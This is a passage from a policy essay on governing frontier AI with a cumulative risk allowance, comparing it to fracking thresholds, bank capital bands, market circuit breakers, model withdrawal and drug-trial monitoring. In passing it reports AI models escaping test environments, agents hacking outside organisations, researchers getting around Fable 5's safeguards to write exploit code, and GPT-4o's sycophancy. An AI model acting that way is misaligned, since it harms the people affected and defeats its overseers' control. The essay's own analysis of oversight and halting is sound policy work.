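The English rule also shows that a strict threshold offers little protection if the pause that follows is too short. Verdon and Bommer note that England had the strictest limit but the mildest consequences for breaching it. They describe a worse case at a geothermal project in Pohang, South Korea, where the red light was set at magnitude 2.0. After a magnitude 3.2 earthquake in April 2017, the operators resumed pumping in August, and a magnitude 5.5 earthquake followed. At both sites, magnitudes after the pause continued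 from where they had left off. A fixed-length AI halt would carry the same danger, because waiting alone doesn't fix whatever caused the warning.

Companies had fought the English limit well before the 2.9 earthquake. Cuadrilla had paused at least five times, and both it and another company, Ineos, said the limit could make the industry unviable, according to Drill or Drop (2019). The government's shale gas commissioner resigned that April in protest at "ridiculously low" thresholds, as Oil & Gas Journal's *UK shale official quits, citing frac ‘ban’* (2019) reports. The government said any review was up to the regulator, and the regulator declined to hold one. The threshold survived, perhaps because ministers could say a separate body was responsible for it. Still, frequent stops at a low level gave companies more occasions to complain than a limit that nobody reaches for years would.

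The regulator suspended fracking at the site after the magnitude 2.9 earthquake, and in November 2019 the government announced a moratorium in England. Liz Truss's government lifted it in September 2022, but the next government restored it a month later. An effective moratorium was in place in June 2026, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Fracking* (2026).

### Capital bands for banks

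US banking law uses bands to deal with regulators who see trouble and do nothing. GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 72 cases in 1991 and judged that bank regulators should have taken stronger measures in 37 of them. Later that year, Congress passed a law requiring "prompt corrective action". It sorts banks into five categories according to their capital, which is the cushion that absorbs losses before depositors lose money. These were the main thresholds in 2011:

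| Category | Capital | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Well capitalised | At least 10% of risk-weighted assets | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | 8–10% | Regulators can restrict some unstable deposits |
| Undercapitalised | 6–8% | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Stricter measures, such as replacing managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

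The financial crisis tested these bands. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) counted 569 banks that fell into the lowest three categories between 2006 and September 2010, of which 270 failed. Every failure cost the deposit insurance fund money. Only 30 of the 569 were open and no longer in trouble at the end of the period. Another 25 banks failed without entering the lowest three categories. The median loss was 27.7% of assets for failed banks that had entered those categories and 29.1% for those that had not.

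People disagree about what this record means. *Fixing prompt corrective action* cites studies that found a higher average loss rate than before the law, but they compare a severe crisis with a different period. When GAO adjusted for the condition of the banks, it found losses one to three percentage points lower under the process, a difference that could be due to chance. A Federal Reserve official quoted by American Banker conceded that the rules don't prevent losses to the fund, but defended them as a way to close hopeless banks promptly and consistently.

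Regulators also told GAO that the rules help state officials close banks despite heavy pressure to keep them open. Banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, a benefit that a count of failures doesn't capture. AI developers might likewise make their work safer to stay out of a restrictive band, provided each has its own share of the allowance. With a single shared total, any allowance that one developer left unused would be available to all of them.

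The main weakness was that a bank's loans can go bad long before the losses show up in its capital. Nearly half of the 270 banks failed within two quarters of becoming undercapitalised. Regulators often knew about the trouble much earlier. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a watch list, for over a year on average. Regulators had the power to act during that time, but in many cases took no enforcement action or waited until the final days.

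The same thing happened in 2023. GAO found that Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank both had strong capital in 2022. Supervisors had noticed problems at both as early as 2018 but never issued an enforcement action, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024). The Federal Reserve downgraded Silicon Valley Bank in June 2022 and began work on an enforcement action that August, but had not finished when the bank failed, as regreport.info's *Regulators, with prior knowledge of issues at failed banks, missed early opportunities* (2023) recounts. GAO has asked Congress to consider triggers based on something other than capital.

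A running total of AI risk, like a bank's capital, shows danger only after it has built up, so the bands should also respond to the current monthly risk. The early restrictions also need to be automatic, because regulators who were allowed but not required to act early often didn't. Even with automatic restrictions, the largest companies may get special treatment. Some officials and an industry group told GAO that large banks short of capital were more likely than small ones to receive financial help or extra time.

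### Racing to use what is left

A visible limit can change how people behave as they approach it. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too far. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7%, stops for another 15 minutes at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. These rules halted trading four times between 9 and 18 March 2020.

Investors who expect a trading halt may rush to sell before it begins, pushing prices down to the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which price swings and trading both surge near the limit, making a halt more likely. The paper's data support the model's predictions. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy raises the opposite possibility, that investors hold back orders that might trigger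 a halt because they don't want to be left unable to trade.

China's experience suggests that closely spaced limits are especially risky. In January 2016, its stock exchanges introduced a 15-minute halt after a fall of 5% and a full closure after a fall of 7%. Prices reached both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, and the authorities then suspended the system. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and contributed to volatility. Once trading resumed after the 5% halt, anyone who wanted to sell knew that a further fall of two percentage points would close the market. The halts explain only part of what happened, because prices were already falling for other reasons.

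The reserve could also prompt AI developers to rush, which could make it too small even if it had looked sufficient. A company that expects a ban on new training runs next month has a reason to start one now, and if the allowance is shared, rivals can use whatever a careful company leaves. If a rush doubles the risk from frontier work in the worked example from 0.05% to 0.10% a month, total monthly risk rises to 0.15%, and a three-month halt that begins at 0.7% ends at 1.15%.

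The comparison with markets is limited because an investor can sell in a fraction of a second, whereas a large training run takes months to prepare and carry out. Companies are more likely to rush to release finished models, which they can do in a day, than to start new training runs. If a company releases a model's weights openly, nobody can reverse the decision.

*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests halting trading when prices become too volatile, rather than when they reach a certain level. In the paper's model, this weakens the magnet effect. An AI regulator could similarly base restrictions on how many months the allowance would last at the current rate of use. A rush to use the allowance would then bring the restrictions forward.

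### An example set of bands

The bands below assume that a halt takes three months and that the published total is a month out of date, so the halt has to begin with four months of allowance left. They apply to the 1% allowance, and the thresholds depend on the monthly risk:

| Allowance left at the current rate | Total at 0.10% a month | Total at 0.15% a month | What applies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
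| 8 months | 0.2% | From the first day | Developers rehearse a shutdown, and assessors publish the total monthly |
| 6 months | 0.4% | 0.1% | No new frontier training runs, and no new frontier models with open weights |
| 4 months | 0.6% | 0.4% | No new frontier deployments, and all other frontier work ends within three months |
| None | 1% | 1% | The full stop is already complete |

If monthly risk reaches 0.25%, a full 1% allowance lasts only four months, so a halt that takes at least that long to complete must begin immediately. A society that finds this unreasonable should either prepare to stop faster or acknowledge that it will accept a total risk above 1%.

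Each restriction should stay in force until developers meet a separate restart condition. It must not lift just because it has reduced monthly risk. If frontier work ended quickly once cumulative risk reached 0.6%, monthly risk would fall to 0.05%, and the remaining 0.4% would appear to be enough for eight months. A badly written rule would then let training resume, as the English rule let Cuadrilla resume pumping.

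These bands start the halt at 0.6% because risk keeps accumulating during the halt and uses up the last 0.4%. The full 1% that society agreed to accept is therefore still used, which answers an objection that supporters of a single hard limit could raise. Developers lose about four months of frontier work, but the total risk a year after the allowance runs out is about 1.6%, compared with 1.8% if a hard limit sets off the same slow halt at 1%. This gain is modest when risk is steady but much larger when risk is climbing.

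More thresholds also give companies more chances to bargain. A company that loses the argument over the 0.4% threshold can start another over 0.6%, and it can point to uncertainty about how much of the allowance has been used. The regulator could limit this by fixing all the thresholds in advance and forbidding anyone to loosen them once the total has entered the first band. Mild early restrictions require less certainty than a halt. A needless rehearsal does little harm, so the F/(F + M) test can justify one even if assessors think the threshold has probably not been reached.

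Some people who oppose a sudden pause may find bands easier to accept. The blogger felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that nobody can time a pause precisely, and that pausing too early would prevent people from learning when the critical period is. The post recommends brakes that governments can apply more or less firmly. Bands only partly address this concern, because existing projects can keep running for the first six months and researchers can study them, but the final stop is still automatic.

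People who think the danger is already too high will object that the bands let development continue. Westover wants companies to slow down now, partly because a costly step today is better evidence of seriousness than a promise to stop later. He also worries that a pause with no set date would surprise people and leave too little time for international coordination. The bands would give other governments several months' notice, but rehearsing a shutdown costs a company little, so it is weak evidence that the company would actually stop. The ban on new training runs is the first real test of whether companies will comply.

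A society could get most of the protection of three bands from a single hard limit at 0.6%, similar to what Verdon and Bommer advise for earthquakes. It would lose the rehearsals and the early brake on a rush, but its regulators would have only one decision to enforce. If they are as reluctant to act as bank regulators have been, one early, automatic stop is probably safer than three bands that they apply late.

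## Whether models already in use should be withdrawn

A full stop prevents new frontier models but lets existing ones keep running. In the worked example, existing models account for 0.03% of the 0.05% monthly risk that remains. If developers withdrew them all, monthly risk would fall to 0.02%. Cumulative risk would then be about 1.2% instead of 1.6% a year after the allowance runs out, and 3.3% instead of 6.8% after ten years.

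### Which risks withdrawal can reduce

Withdrawing a model reduces risks that continue while it is running, such as the chance that a criminal uses it to design a weapon, but not one-off risks already taken, such as the chance that it would break out of its test environment during development.

Suppose developing a model carried a one-off risk of 0.10%, and using it adds 0.01% a month. After five months, the model has added 0.15% to the running total. Withdrawing it avoids a further 0.01% a month but does not reduce the 0.15%, so the choice depends only on whether another month of benefits justifies another 0.01%. The risk already taken is not a reason to keep the model, though the developer might argue that society should at least get the benefits in return.

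Withdrawal also has to cover the developer's own use. A company that withdraws a model from customers but keeps running thousands of copies internally has removed the risk that criminals misuse it, but not the risk that the model acts against the company's intentions.

### The case for withdrawal

A model can become more dangerous after release, as users find ways to get more out of it, so existing models may not be the known danger that supporters of a capability freeze take them to be. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that raises the number of prompts customers can send each hour. Customers' autonomous agents had kept stalling at the old limit, and now they work. Soon somebody uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company's long record of safe commercial use came from a period when the agents didn't work.

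Experience with a model provides strong evidence about everyday misuse but much weaker evidence about rare catastrophes. An exception for existing models is also hard to defend if the allowance is treated as a strict limit, since a month of their risk counts as much as a month of risk from new ones.

### The case for leaving models in place

People come to depend on the models they use, so withdrawing a model can do more harm the longer it has been available. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown could break customers' software and, in some industries, cause deaths. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many people could have built anything important on either. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and power companies have used for two years would be much harder.

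Some of that use also makes the world safer. In June 2026, US government restrictions led Anthropic to suspend its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are unusually good at finding flaws in software. More than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives protested that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). A former White House cyber official warned that blunt restrictions could slow repairs and push people towards less transparent workarounds. The executives had a commercial interest in getting the models back. Their argument is still sound, but it supports keeping access for vetted security teams more strongly than for everyone.

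Users may also move to less safe models. If a quarter of the withdrawn model's use moved to models four times as dangerous for the same amount of use, withdrawal would not reduce the total risk. Four days after the suspension, Gordon (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that analysts expected it to boost Chinese open-weight models. This was only a prediction, and Chinese models already held the top four places on OpenRouter, a popular platform for accessing AI models, in the week the suspension began. Price may explain much of their popularity, since DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens and Fable 5 cost $50.

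Criminals who switched from a withdrawn model to one still available would probably lose some capability. DeepSeek estimated that its model was three to six months behind the frontier. But that gap would shrink during a long halt, which would reduce the benefit of withdrawal.

The possible side effects can be added to the worked example. Suppose withdrawal adds 0.01% a month because users move to less safe models and another 0.01% because defenders repair software more slowly. Suppose also that limits on the riskiest uses could remove two-thirds of the risk from models in use, without driving many people away:

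| Response after a full stop | Risk from models in use | Other risk | Monthly total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave models alone | 0.03% | 0.02% | 0.05% |
| Limit the riskiest uses | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Withdraw models, with no side effects | 0% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Withdraw models, with both side effects | 0% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

With these invented figures, targeted limits are better than withdrawal once the side effects exceed 0.01% a month. Withdrawal is better if the danger comes from the model itself rather than from a few kinds of use.

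### Measures short of removal

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it in many ways. O'Brien and colleagues call these measures deployment corrections and sort them into five groups:

| What the developer restricts | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Users | Block known abusers, or admit only approved customers |
| Volume | Cap prompts per hour, or the number of users |
| Functions | Filter dangerous answers, or stop customers from retraining the model |
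| Uses and tools | Ban high-stakes uses, or cut off web browsing and other software |
| The whole model | Remove it from the market, cut the power, or destroy the weights |

Developers can combine these measures. In the scenario with the autonomous agents, the company restores the old cap on prompts but exempts emergency services and energy companies that it approved in advance. Developers can also set some corrections to begin automatically, which helps when a failure spreads too quickly for managers to meet first.

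A cap on volume mainly delays an attack. If an attack needs 1,000 attempts and each account gets ten a day, an attacker with one account needs 100 days, during which the developer may notice. An attacker with 100 accounts needs only one day, so the cap's effectiveness depends on checking who the users are. Limits on users also do little to prevent harm a model might cause while an approved customer is using it properly.

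A 2024 follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, adds that developers need continuous monitoring and preset thresholds for using these corrections. Otherwise a company has to decide during an emergency how serious the problem is.

Developers now use several of these restrictions. Google released Gemini 4 Argon only to a limited group in September 2026, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports. Gizmodo describes a staggered release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in which the US government approved access "customer by customer". Anthropic limited what Fable 5 would do for AI researchers, which is directly relevant to the worry about models building their successors. Fortune (2026) reports that the limits angered both safety experts and the company's critics, and that one researcher complained Anthropic had taken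 away access in an "under the table fashion".

Holding a model back is easier than withdrawing it. OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. No customers had to switch to another model, because none had built anything on Astra.

### The return of GPT-4o

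Users can strongly resist losing a model, even when the company offers them a newer one. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Paying customers protested, and the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). Some of them had become attached to the model. OpenAI (2026) said they liked its warmth and wanted more time to move creative work to another model.

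OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users chose it each day. That is still 100,000 people for every 100 million users, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports another user revolt. Developers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

This was a commercial retirement rather than a safety recall, and users might accept a withdrawal more readily if they knew the model was dangerous. But critics had called a version of GPT-4o sycophantic because it flattered and agreed with people too readily, and some users may have become attached to it for that reason. A regulator therefore shouldn't treat users' loyalty to a model as evidence that it is safe. The slow retirement went better than the sudden one, partly because OpenAI had spent the intervening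 months making its newer models warmer and easier to customise. A society with a risk allowance could similarly have developers build replacements for important uses before the total risk reaches the limit.

### The suspension of Fable 5

The clearest case of a government forcing a frontier model out of use began three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic also launched Mythos 5 that day, a version with fewer safeguards, for selected security organisations. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that made it identify several software flaws and write code to exploit one of them. PBS reports that the potential harm alarmed national security officials.

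At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to cut off all foreign nationals. Although the order covered only some users, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The withdrawal was fast. Willison (2026), who was sending Fable 5 a test message about once a minute, recorded the first failure a little over four and a half hours after the order arrived. At the worked example's rate of 0.03% a month, models in use would add about 0.0002% to the cumulative risk in that time. A society can therefore keep running hosted models until much closer to its limit than it can continue training, provided that customers have an alternative. Here they had one, because Anthropic's older models stayed available and the error message directed users to one of them, Opus 4.8.

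Restoring access took nearly three weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more programming requests that are harmless, which Fable 5 then passes to Opus 4.8. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved them on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow weakness, but accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair legal process. The company later found that weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same exploit.

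If so, withdrawing Fable 5 alone did little to reduce this particular danger. But if ten models can all help with the same attack, each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its model alone would achieve almost nothing, even though withdrawing all ten could achieve a great deal. A cumulative allowance counts the risk from all ten, so the regulator has to consider them together.

Anthropic has since proposed scoring such weaknesses on four points: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into a real attack, and how easy they are to discover. Companies and governments could then match the strength of their response to the score. Officials had no such scale in June, and sources in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) said the government had hastily taken a sweeping measure instead of a targeted one. The first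 point has the same flaw as Anthropic's defence of Fable 5, because a dangerous ability scores low once enough models have it.

### What EU law allows

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, gives the European Commission the power to request, "where necessary and appropriate", that the developer of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it (European Commission, *Article 93*). In EU product law, withdrawal generally means ending further supply, while a recall also covers what customers already have.

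The Commission can back a request to withdraw a model with fines of up to 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). A developer can also offer to reduce the danger by other means, and the Commission can make that promise binding instead of removing the model.

These powers have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with developers as the preferred first step, with formal powers available if those fail. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, after AI agents hacked outside organisations, a Commission spokesman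 said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

A recall still seems some way off. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 6 December the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies about the incidents, and that formal investigations could open that month. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the act covers a model that escapes during testing. If it doesn't, the Commission could remove a model from sale while a more dangerous one kept running inside the company.

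The power also applies only within the EU. If Europeans accounted for a fifth of the use and the risk in the worked example, withdrawing every model from the EU would cut the risk only from 0.03% to 0.024%. Europeans would lose the benefits of the models but still face most of the danger, since a catastrophe that started elsewhere could reach them.

### Why nobody can recall open or stolen weights

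All of these measures require the developer to control access to the model. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy the files, run them offline and retrain the model to ignore its safeguards. The developer can't see requests to these copies, so it can't block users or filter answers. Removing the official download stops some newcomers, but one remaining copy is enough to make more. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework because restrictions on them are "largely unenforceable".

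Stolen weights are just as hard to recall, and the thief has reason to hide them. They can also make other models more dangerous. In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, people use one company's leaked model to devise attacks on a second company's filters. The second company has to withdraw its model completely because it fears the attackers could also hack into approved customers' accounts.

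The figure of 0.02% after withdrawal is therefore too low if some models in use have open weights. If those models cause 0.01 percentage points of the 0.03% monthly risk from models in use, withdrawal leaves a total monthly risk of 0.03%, and no later decision can remove the extra 0.01 points.

An allowance should treat open and hosted models differently for this reason. A regulator can count a hosted model's risk month by month, since it can order the developer to switch the model off. Releasing open weights commits society to all of the later risk at once, so the whole expected amount should count on the day of release:

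risk counted at release ≈ r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Here r₁ is the risk the model is expected to add in its first month, and n is the number of months that people will keep using it. Suppose a model adds 0.002% in its first month and people use it for five years. The amount to count depends heavily on what happens to its risk over that time:

| Monthly risk after release | Risk to count at release |
| --- | --- |
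| Halves each year as attackers move to stronger models | About 0.035% |
| Stays the same | 0.12% |
| Doubles each year as people build better tools for it | About 1.04% |

The release would fit within the remaining 0.05% of the allowance only in the first case. In the last, a model that looked almost harmless in its first month would use up more than a whole 1% allowance. The regulator should also count risk that falls after the allowance period ends, or developers would have a reason to release weights on the last day. It should count this risk once, at release, and not add it again each month.

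For a hosted model, the regulator should count the chance of theft in the same way. If thieves have a 5% chance of stealing a model that would then add 0.12% over its lifetime, the expected addition is 0.006%. A confirmed theft would raise that to the full 0.12%. After a model is withdrawn from customers, it can still be stolen as long as the developer keeps a copy. Deleting every copy would prevent that, but researchers could no longer study the model and the developer couldn't restore it if the withdrawal was a mistake. Keeping one copy offline under heavy guard seems a reasonable compromise for most models.

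## Who should have the power to halt

The company that built a model has a conflict of interest in deciding whether to halt it, because it will usually lose money from a halt. Medicine has dealt with a similar conflict for decades, because a drug company may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a drug by the time its trial results look bad. In many large trials, a committee of outside experts watches the results and advises the company. A government agency can also stop a trial against the company's wishes.

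### How a trial committee works

In a typical large drug trial, some patients get the new drug and others, the control group, get a placebo or an existing treatment. The patients, their doctors and the sponsor, which is the company paying for the trial, don't know who is getting which. A data monitoring committee does know, and its members are usually doctors and statisticians from outside the company. They work under a charter that sets in advance when they will meet and what results would justify stopping the trial.

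At each meeting, an independent statistician shows the committee the results for each group. The members discuss them without the sponsor in the room, then recommend that the trial continue, change or stop. They generally keep the results confidential so that an early trend can't influence the people running the trial. The sponsor makes the final decision and could ignore a recommendation to stop, but it would then have to defend itself to regulators and perhaps in court.

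### Why repeated looks need a stricter boundary

A committee that checks the results many times is more likely to be misled by chance. Suppose a trial with two equal groups will end after 500 deaths, and the committee looks after every 100. The strength of the evidence at each look is roughly:

z = difference in deaths ÷ √(total deaths)

By the usual standard, a result is significant if z is at least 1.96, which happens only 5% of the time when the drug has no effect. After 100 deaths, a split of 60 to 40 would be significant. But with five chances to reach that threshold, the probability of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%.

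The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a solution in 1979. Their rule demands very strong evidence at first and less later, so that the overall probability of a false alarm stays at 5%. With five looks, the boundary at look k is 2.04 × √(5 ÷ k):

| Total deaths | z needed | Chance of a gap this large if the drug has no effect | Split needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 4.56 | 0.0005% | 73 to 27 |
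| 200 | 3.23 | 0.13% | 123 to 77 |
| 300 | 2.63 | 0.8% | 173 to 127 |
| 400 | 2.28 | 2.3% | 223 to 177 |
| 500 | 2.04 | 4.1% | 273 to 227 |

The gap needed is always 46 deaths, which is extreme after 100 deaths and modest after 500. Committees mostly use boundaries like this to decide whether a drug works well enough to end the trial early. They often accept weaker evidence that a drug is doing harm.

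An AI regulator should make the same distinction. A strict early boundary on halts would be a mistake if a missed halt is much worse than a needless one, but a strict boundary on restarts makes sense. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a restart test by luck and its developer gets five independent attempts, the chance of passing at least once is 23%. Lowering the chance to 1% per test would reduce the total to just under 5%.

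### A trial that stopped and one that continued

Pfizer hoped that torcetrapib, a drug that raises "good" cholesterol, would prevent heart attacks. About 15,000 patients in its main trial took a standard cholesterol drug, and half of them also took torcetrapib. By the end of November 2006, 82 patients taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the control group. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 0.7% of the time. The gap would not have crossed the O'Brien-Fleming boundary in the example above, but it was evidence of harm.

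The committee recommended stopping, and Pfizer ended the trial on 2 December. It had spent about $800 million on the drug, and its shares fell by about a tenth on the next trading day. In 2007, Barter and colleagues reported a final count of 93 deaths among patients given the drug and 59 in the control group. So an advisory committee can stop a very expensive project when the evidence is clear and the sponsor would face lawsuits for continuing.

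The committee for a trial of Merck's painkiller Vioxx made the opposite choice. The trial compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 patients. Documents from later lawsuits show that by December 1999, 79 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. The committee let the trial run to its planned end a few months later. One reason was that nobody could tell whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, because every patient took one of the two drugs.

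Critics also objected that the committee's chair owned shares in Merck and agreed to do paid consulting for the company. Merck sold Vioxx until 2004, when another trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Stopping the earlier trial would have protected few of its participants, because they were nearly finished, but it might have warned millions of later users.

### How the FDA orders a halt

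The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can halt a drug trial without the company's agreement. A company must apply to the agency before it tests a new drug on people, and it can begin after 30 days unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold, an order that delays or suspends a trial. Section 312.42 of the FDA's regulations, *Clinical holds and requests for modification*, bars anyone from receiving the drug in a proposed study that is on hold. If the study is already under way, the company can't enrol new patients, and existing patients should stop taking the drug unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

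The FDA can put an early trial on hold if it would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury. It can also do so if the researchers are unqualified, if the company's briefing for them is misleading, or if the company hasn't provided enough information to assess the risk. It can put a later trial on hold for these reasons too, or if the design clearly can't meet the trial's objectives. The rule on missing information would be especially useful for AI, because a regulator could stop a project without proving that it was dangerous.

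The procedure has deadlines for the agency as well as the company:

| Step | What the rules require |
| --- | --- |
| Before a hold | The FDA tries to settle the problem with the company, unless patients face immediate and serious danger |
| The order | The FDA can give it by telephone, but must explain it in writing within 30 days |
| A request to lift it | The FDA must answer within 30 days of a complete response from the company |
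| Restart | The trial generally resumes only after the FDA tells the company that it may |

In 1997, Congress put into law a 30-day deadline for the FDA to answer requests to lift a hold (Federal Register, 1998). The FDA can refuse, and a company that disagrees can appeal within the agency, but the hold stays in force during the appeal.

According to an FDA guide, discussion resolves most potential holds on clinical trials before the agency issues them. Holds are still fairly common. Lapteva and Pariser (2016) examined about 1,400 new applications to the FDA's drug centre in 2013 and found that the agency put about 9% on hold. FDA officials therefore get regular practice at stopping trials, and companies treat a hold as an ordinary business risk. An AI regulator might go years without ordering a halt, and its first order would probably set off a much larger political fight than an FDA hold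 does.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The 82 deaths in the torcetrapib group were alarming because only 51 people died in the control group. AI regulators have no control group, since nobody can observe a second world in which frontier development stopped. They can compare an old model with a new one on the same tasks to see whether the new one cheats or breaks rules more often. But they would still have to guess how much any extra cheating or rule-breaking adds to the chance of catastrophe.

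The committee monitoring the torcetrapib trial could count 133 deaths, but an AI regulator has to act before the first catastrophe. Stopping boundaries such as O'Brien and Fleming's rely on counted events, so they can apply to failed safety tests and security breaches but not to the running total of risk, which assessors can only estimate.

Doctors at many hospitals examine the patients in a drug trial and keep their records, so hiding dozens of deaths would require a large conspiracy. But most of the evidence about a frontier model is on its developer's computers. The FDA can demand data because testing a new drug on people without its permission is illegal. An AI evaluator who can only ask for data has much less power.

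### Company boards

A company's directors can act fastest, because they already have authority over its staff and computers. But developers' safety frameworks mostly say the company "may consider" a pause, and often leave it unclear who makes the final decision. Directors also answer to investors, who would bear much of the loss from a halt.

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt the release of a model under commitments OpenAI made to Delaware's attorney general in 2025, but that power doesn't clearly cover training or internal use. Formal authority may also be hard to use when a company's staff and investors object. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within a week. A board that tried to stop frontier work could face a similar revolt, though the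 2023 dispute wasn't about halting a model.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor whose access inside a developer is similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a good reason for having them, which is that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because it arose much earlier in development. Evaluators also need to see whether the developer's monitoring covers all its internal uses.

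Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants outsiders to know nearly as much about its systems as it does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that a METR team has company equipment, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower, although Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will study whether models try to undermine their developers' control. The research nonprofit Transluce will spend six weeks on OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

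| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's risk assessors do | Its findings, after redactions in set categories that Anthropic interprets |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, after redactions of confidential material |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and safety documents | One report, with no results on models that only OpenAI uses |

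None of these terms gives an evaluator the power to stop anything. The evaluator's role is advisory, like a trial committee's, except that the company being advised also has a say in what the evaluator sees. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and approves the individual staff members. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, which will receive its complete findings. The public won't learn what Transluce finds in models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be the most dangerous.

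Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but says it doesn't meet Altman's pledge. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

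### Whether evaluators can be independent

Critics doubt that evaluators would be an effective check even with full access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, close social ties to the industry and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

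In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) concentrates on evaluators' pay. He reports seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator who does similar work at the next desk for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one of those jobs. If the company or its investors raise the evaluator's pay to match, they are paying for their own inspection. Karpf compares this arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

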